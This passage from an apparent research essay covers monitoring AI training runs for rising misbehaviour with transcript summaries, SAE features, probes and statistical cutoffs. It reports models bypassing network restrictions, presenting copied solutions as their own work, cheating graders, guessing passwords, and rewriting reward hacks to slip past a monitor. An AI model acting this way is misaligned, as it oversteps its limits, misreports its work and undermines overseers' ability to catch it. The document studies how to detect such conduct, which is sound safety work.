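Anthropic's system cards describe the most extensive monitoring of this kind that a developer has published. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was, and researchers reviewed the results at many points during training. The most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, the same rates as in the example above. A sample of 300,000 would contain about 150 attempts and 30 successes, enough to estimate how common the behavior was. The card doesn't report whether the behavior became more common over training.

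A separate pipeline monitored the model's activations. The team chose SAE features for a list of concepts, such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and added others they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts. They periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those where a feature's maximum activation was in the top 1% of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept. Researchers read the most concerning of the remaining groups.

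The team mostly chose the concepts beforehand and didn't test for change over time, so this pipeline isn't a trend scan. It also has no error rate. By design, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts even when nothing is wrong, so for a behavior that occurs in 0.05% of transcripts, at most about one flag in 20 would be correct. The flags still led to useful discoveries. For example, a feature for guilt fired when the model emptied files it had been asked to delete, which exposed a bug in the training task, which provided no tool for deleting files.

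Anthropic ran probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognize a concept in a model's activations, on every transcript for most of the post-training of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model was copying from a reference solution and presenting the result as its own engineering. The label "bored" was wrong, or at least irrelevant, but the flag was useful because it pointed to a transcript worth investigating.

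The same card shows that SAEs can miss a real trend. The team measured how often the model seemed to be thinking about how its work would be graded. They mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. In the coding tasks most open to exploitation, this grader awareness increased over training, and so did a separate measure based on the model's written reasoning. The team couldn't measure grader awareness with SAEs, and they suspect that their SAEs lacked the right features or that their method of interpreting features was inadequate. A scan of those SAE features would probably have missed the trend. The team analyzed a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, so the increase may not be typical of the final training run.

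In September 2026, Anthropic sampled episodes at every training step of Claude Mythos 5.1 and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether Mythos 5.1 had cheated and earned a reward for it. The rate was about 0.06% on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models, and stayed roughly stable over training. The team also tracked how often the model's text expressed awareness of a grader. This was much more common in long episodes, and episode lengths shifted during training, so the team separated long episodes from short ones. Within each group, the rate hardly changed.

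In that same run, researchers reading transcripts caught a problem fairly early, but not in time to prevent it. Some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. An audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged or allowed some kind of hacking, and the team removed those environments from future training runs. When they tested the finished model on new tasks with a login screen, it tried to guess the credentials every time, as did all the earlier production models they tested.

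Finding out what such monitoring misses is harder. In its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports testing a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking. The monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe issues. Some of the hacks it missed look much like ordinary work, such as doing only the part of a task that counts toward the grade, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it. When Mythos Preview rewrote detectable examples to make them less obvious, a single attempt never brought a hack below the severe threshold, but up to 50 attempts with access to the monitor's reasoning brought about 40% of them below it. These tests covered known types of hack, so the 90% figure may not apply to behavior that nobody has thought of.

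Anthropic wants better monitoring of activations because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may catch less (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But monitors that read activations have reliability problems too. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, Anthropic warns that the natural language autoencoder can hallucinate, and doesn't treat its descriptions as a reliable record of what the model is thinking.

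### The price of a false flag

One view is that a team should accept many false flags, because flags are only leads and take little work to follow up. Suppose a scan covers 11,000 transcripts, every feature normally fires in 1 transcript in 10,000, and ten features rise to 5 in 10,000. Flagging every feature that fires in at least four transcripts would catch about eight of the ten, along with about 6,800 false flags. The Bonferroni cutoff would require a feature to fire in at least 11 transcripts. It would almost certainly produce no false flags, but it would have less than a 3% chance of detecting each real change.

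The lenient list contains about 850 flags for every real change. If an LLM can check a flag for ten cents, each real change costs about $85 to find. If a person needs ten minutes per flag at $100 an hour, each one costs about $14,000. The alternative is to keep the strict cutoff and collect 36,000 more transcripts. At the Diplomacy project's average of about $4.70 per game, including training, that would cost about $170,000. A large developer would pay far less, since its training produces the transcripts anyway and it would pay extra only for scoring.

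The opposing view is that researchers have limited time and attention. Checking 6,800 flags at ten minutes each takes over 1,100 hours, and the training run may end first. People who find nothing in hundreds of flags may also start to skim and miss real ones. If an LLM screens the flags first and discards 99% of the false ones and 20% of the real ones, people have about 75 left to read, six of them real, which takes about 12 hours. The team would have to measure both percentages, for example by planting known cases among the flags, because the list would be about as short if the LLM discarded most of the real changes.

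The right cutoff also depends on what the team does with a flag. Reading a few more transcripts takes little time, so a list can be useful even if 90% of its flags are false. Pausing a large training run or removing half of its tasks is expensive, and publishing a claim that training causes a behavior can mislead other researchers. The team can use a lenient list to choose what to read next, but should run a test on new transcripts with a controlled error rate before taking any of these bigger steps.

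### Spending the error budget unevenly

A team can also loosen the Bonferroni cutoff by testing fewer features. Some features fire so rarely that they could never pass. Suppose the test asks whether a feature fires more often in the second half of training than in the first, with equal numbers of transcripts in each. Even if all of a feature's firings fall in the second half, it needs at least 23 of them to pass, because the chance of that happening at random is 1/2²³ for 23 firings, just below the cutoff of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, and 1/2²² for 22, just above it. Dropping features with fewer than 23 total firings therefore shortens the list without removing any that could have passed. This filter is fair because the total doesn't depend on when the firings happened. Filtering by the difference between the two halves would be unfair, because the test measures that difference.

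Removing 90% of the features makes the cutoff ten times as lenient, but detecting the rise from 1 to 5 in 10,000 would still require 41,000 transcripts, down from 47,000. A stricter filter, such as keeping only the most active features, would remove the rare behaviors that the team most wants to catch.

Weighted testing keeps every feature but divides the permitted error unequally. Suppose a team picks 1,000 features related to deception, sabotage and similar concerns, and gives them half of the 5%. Each of these features has a cutoff of 0.025/1,000, about 130 times as lenient as before, while the cutoff for the other 261,144 becomes about twice as strict. The required sample falls from 47,000 transcripts to 34,000 for the favored features and rises only to 49,000 for the rest. The overall chance of any false finding is still at most 5%.

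This would suit a developer that already has a list of worrying concepts, as Anthropic does, but also wants to notice unexpected changes. The weights can come from the features' labels or from earlier runs. If the labels are wrong, the team loses some power to detect real changes, but the error guarantee still holds. The team must fix the weights before looking at the new run, because giving more weight to features that have already started to rise would use the same transcripts both to choose features and to test them.
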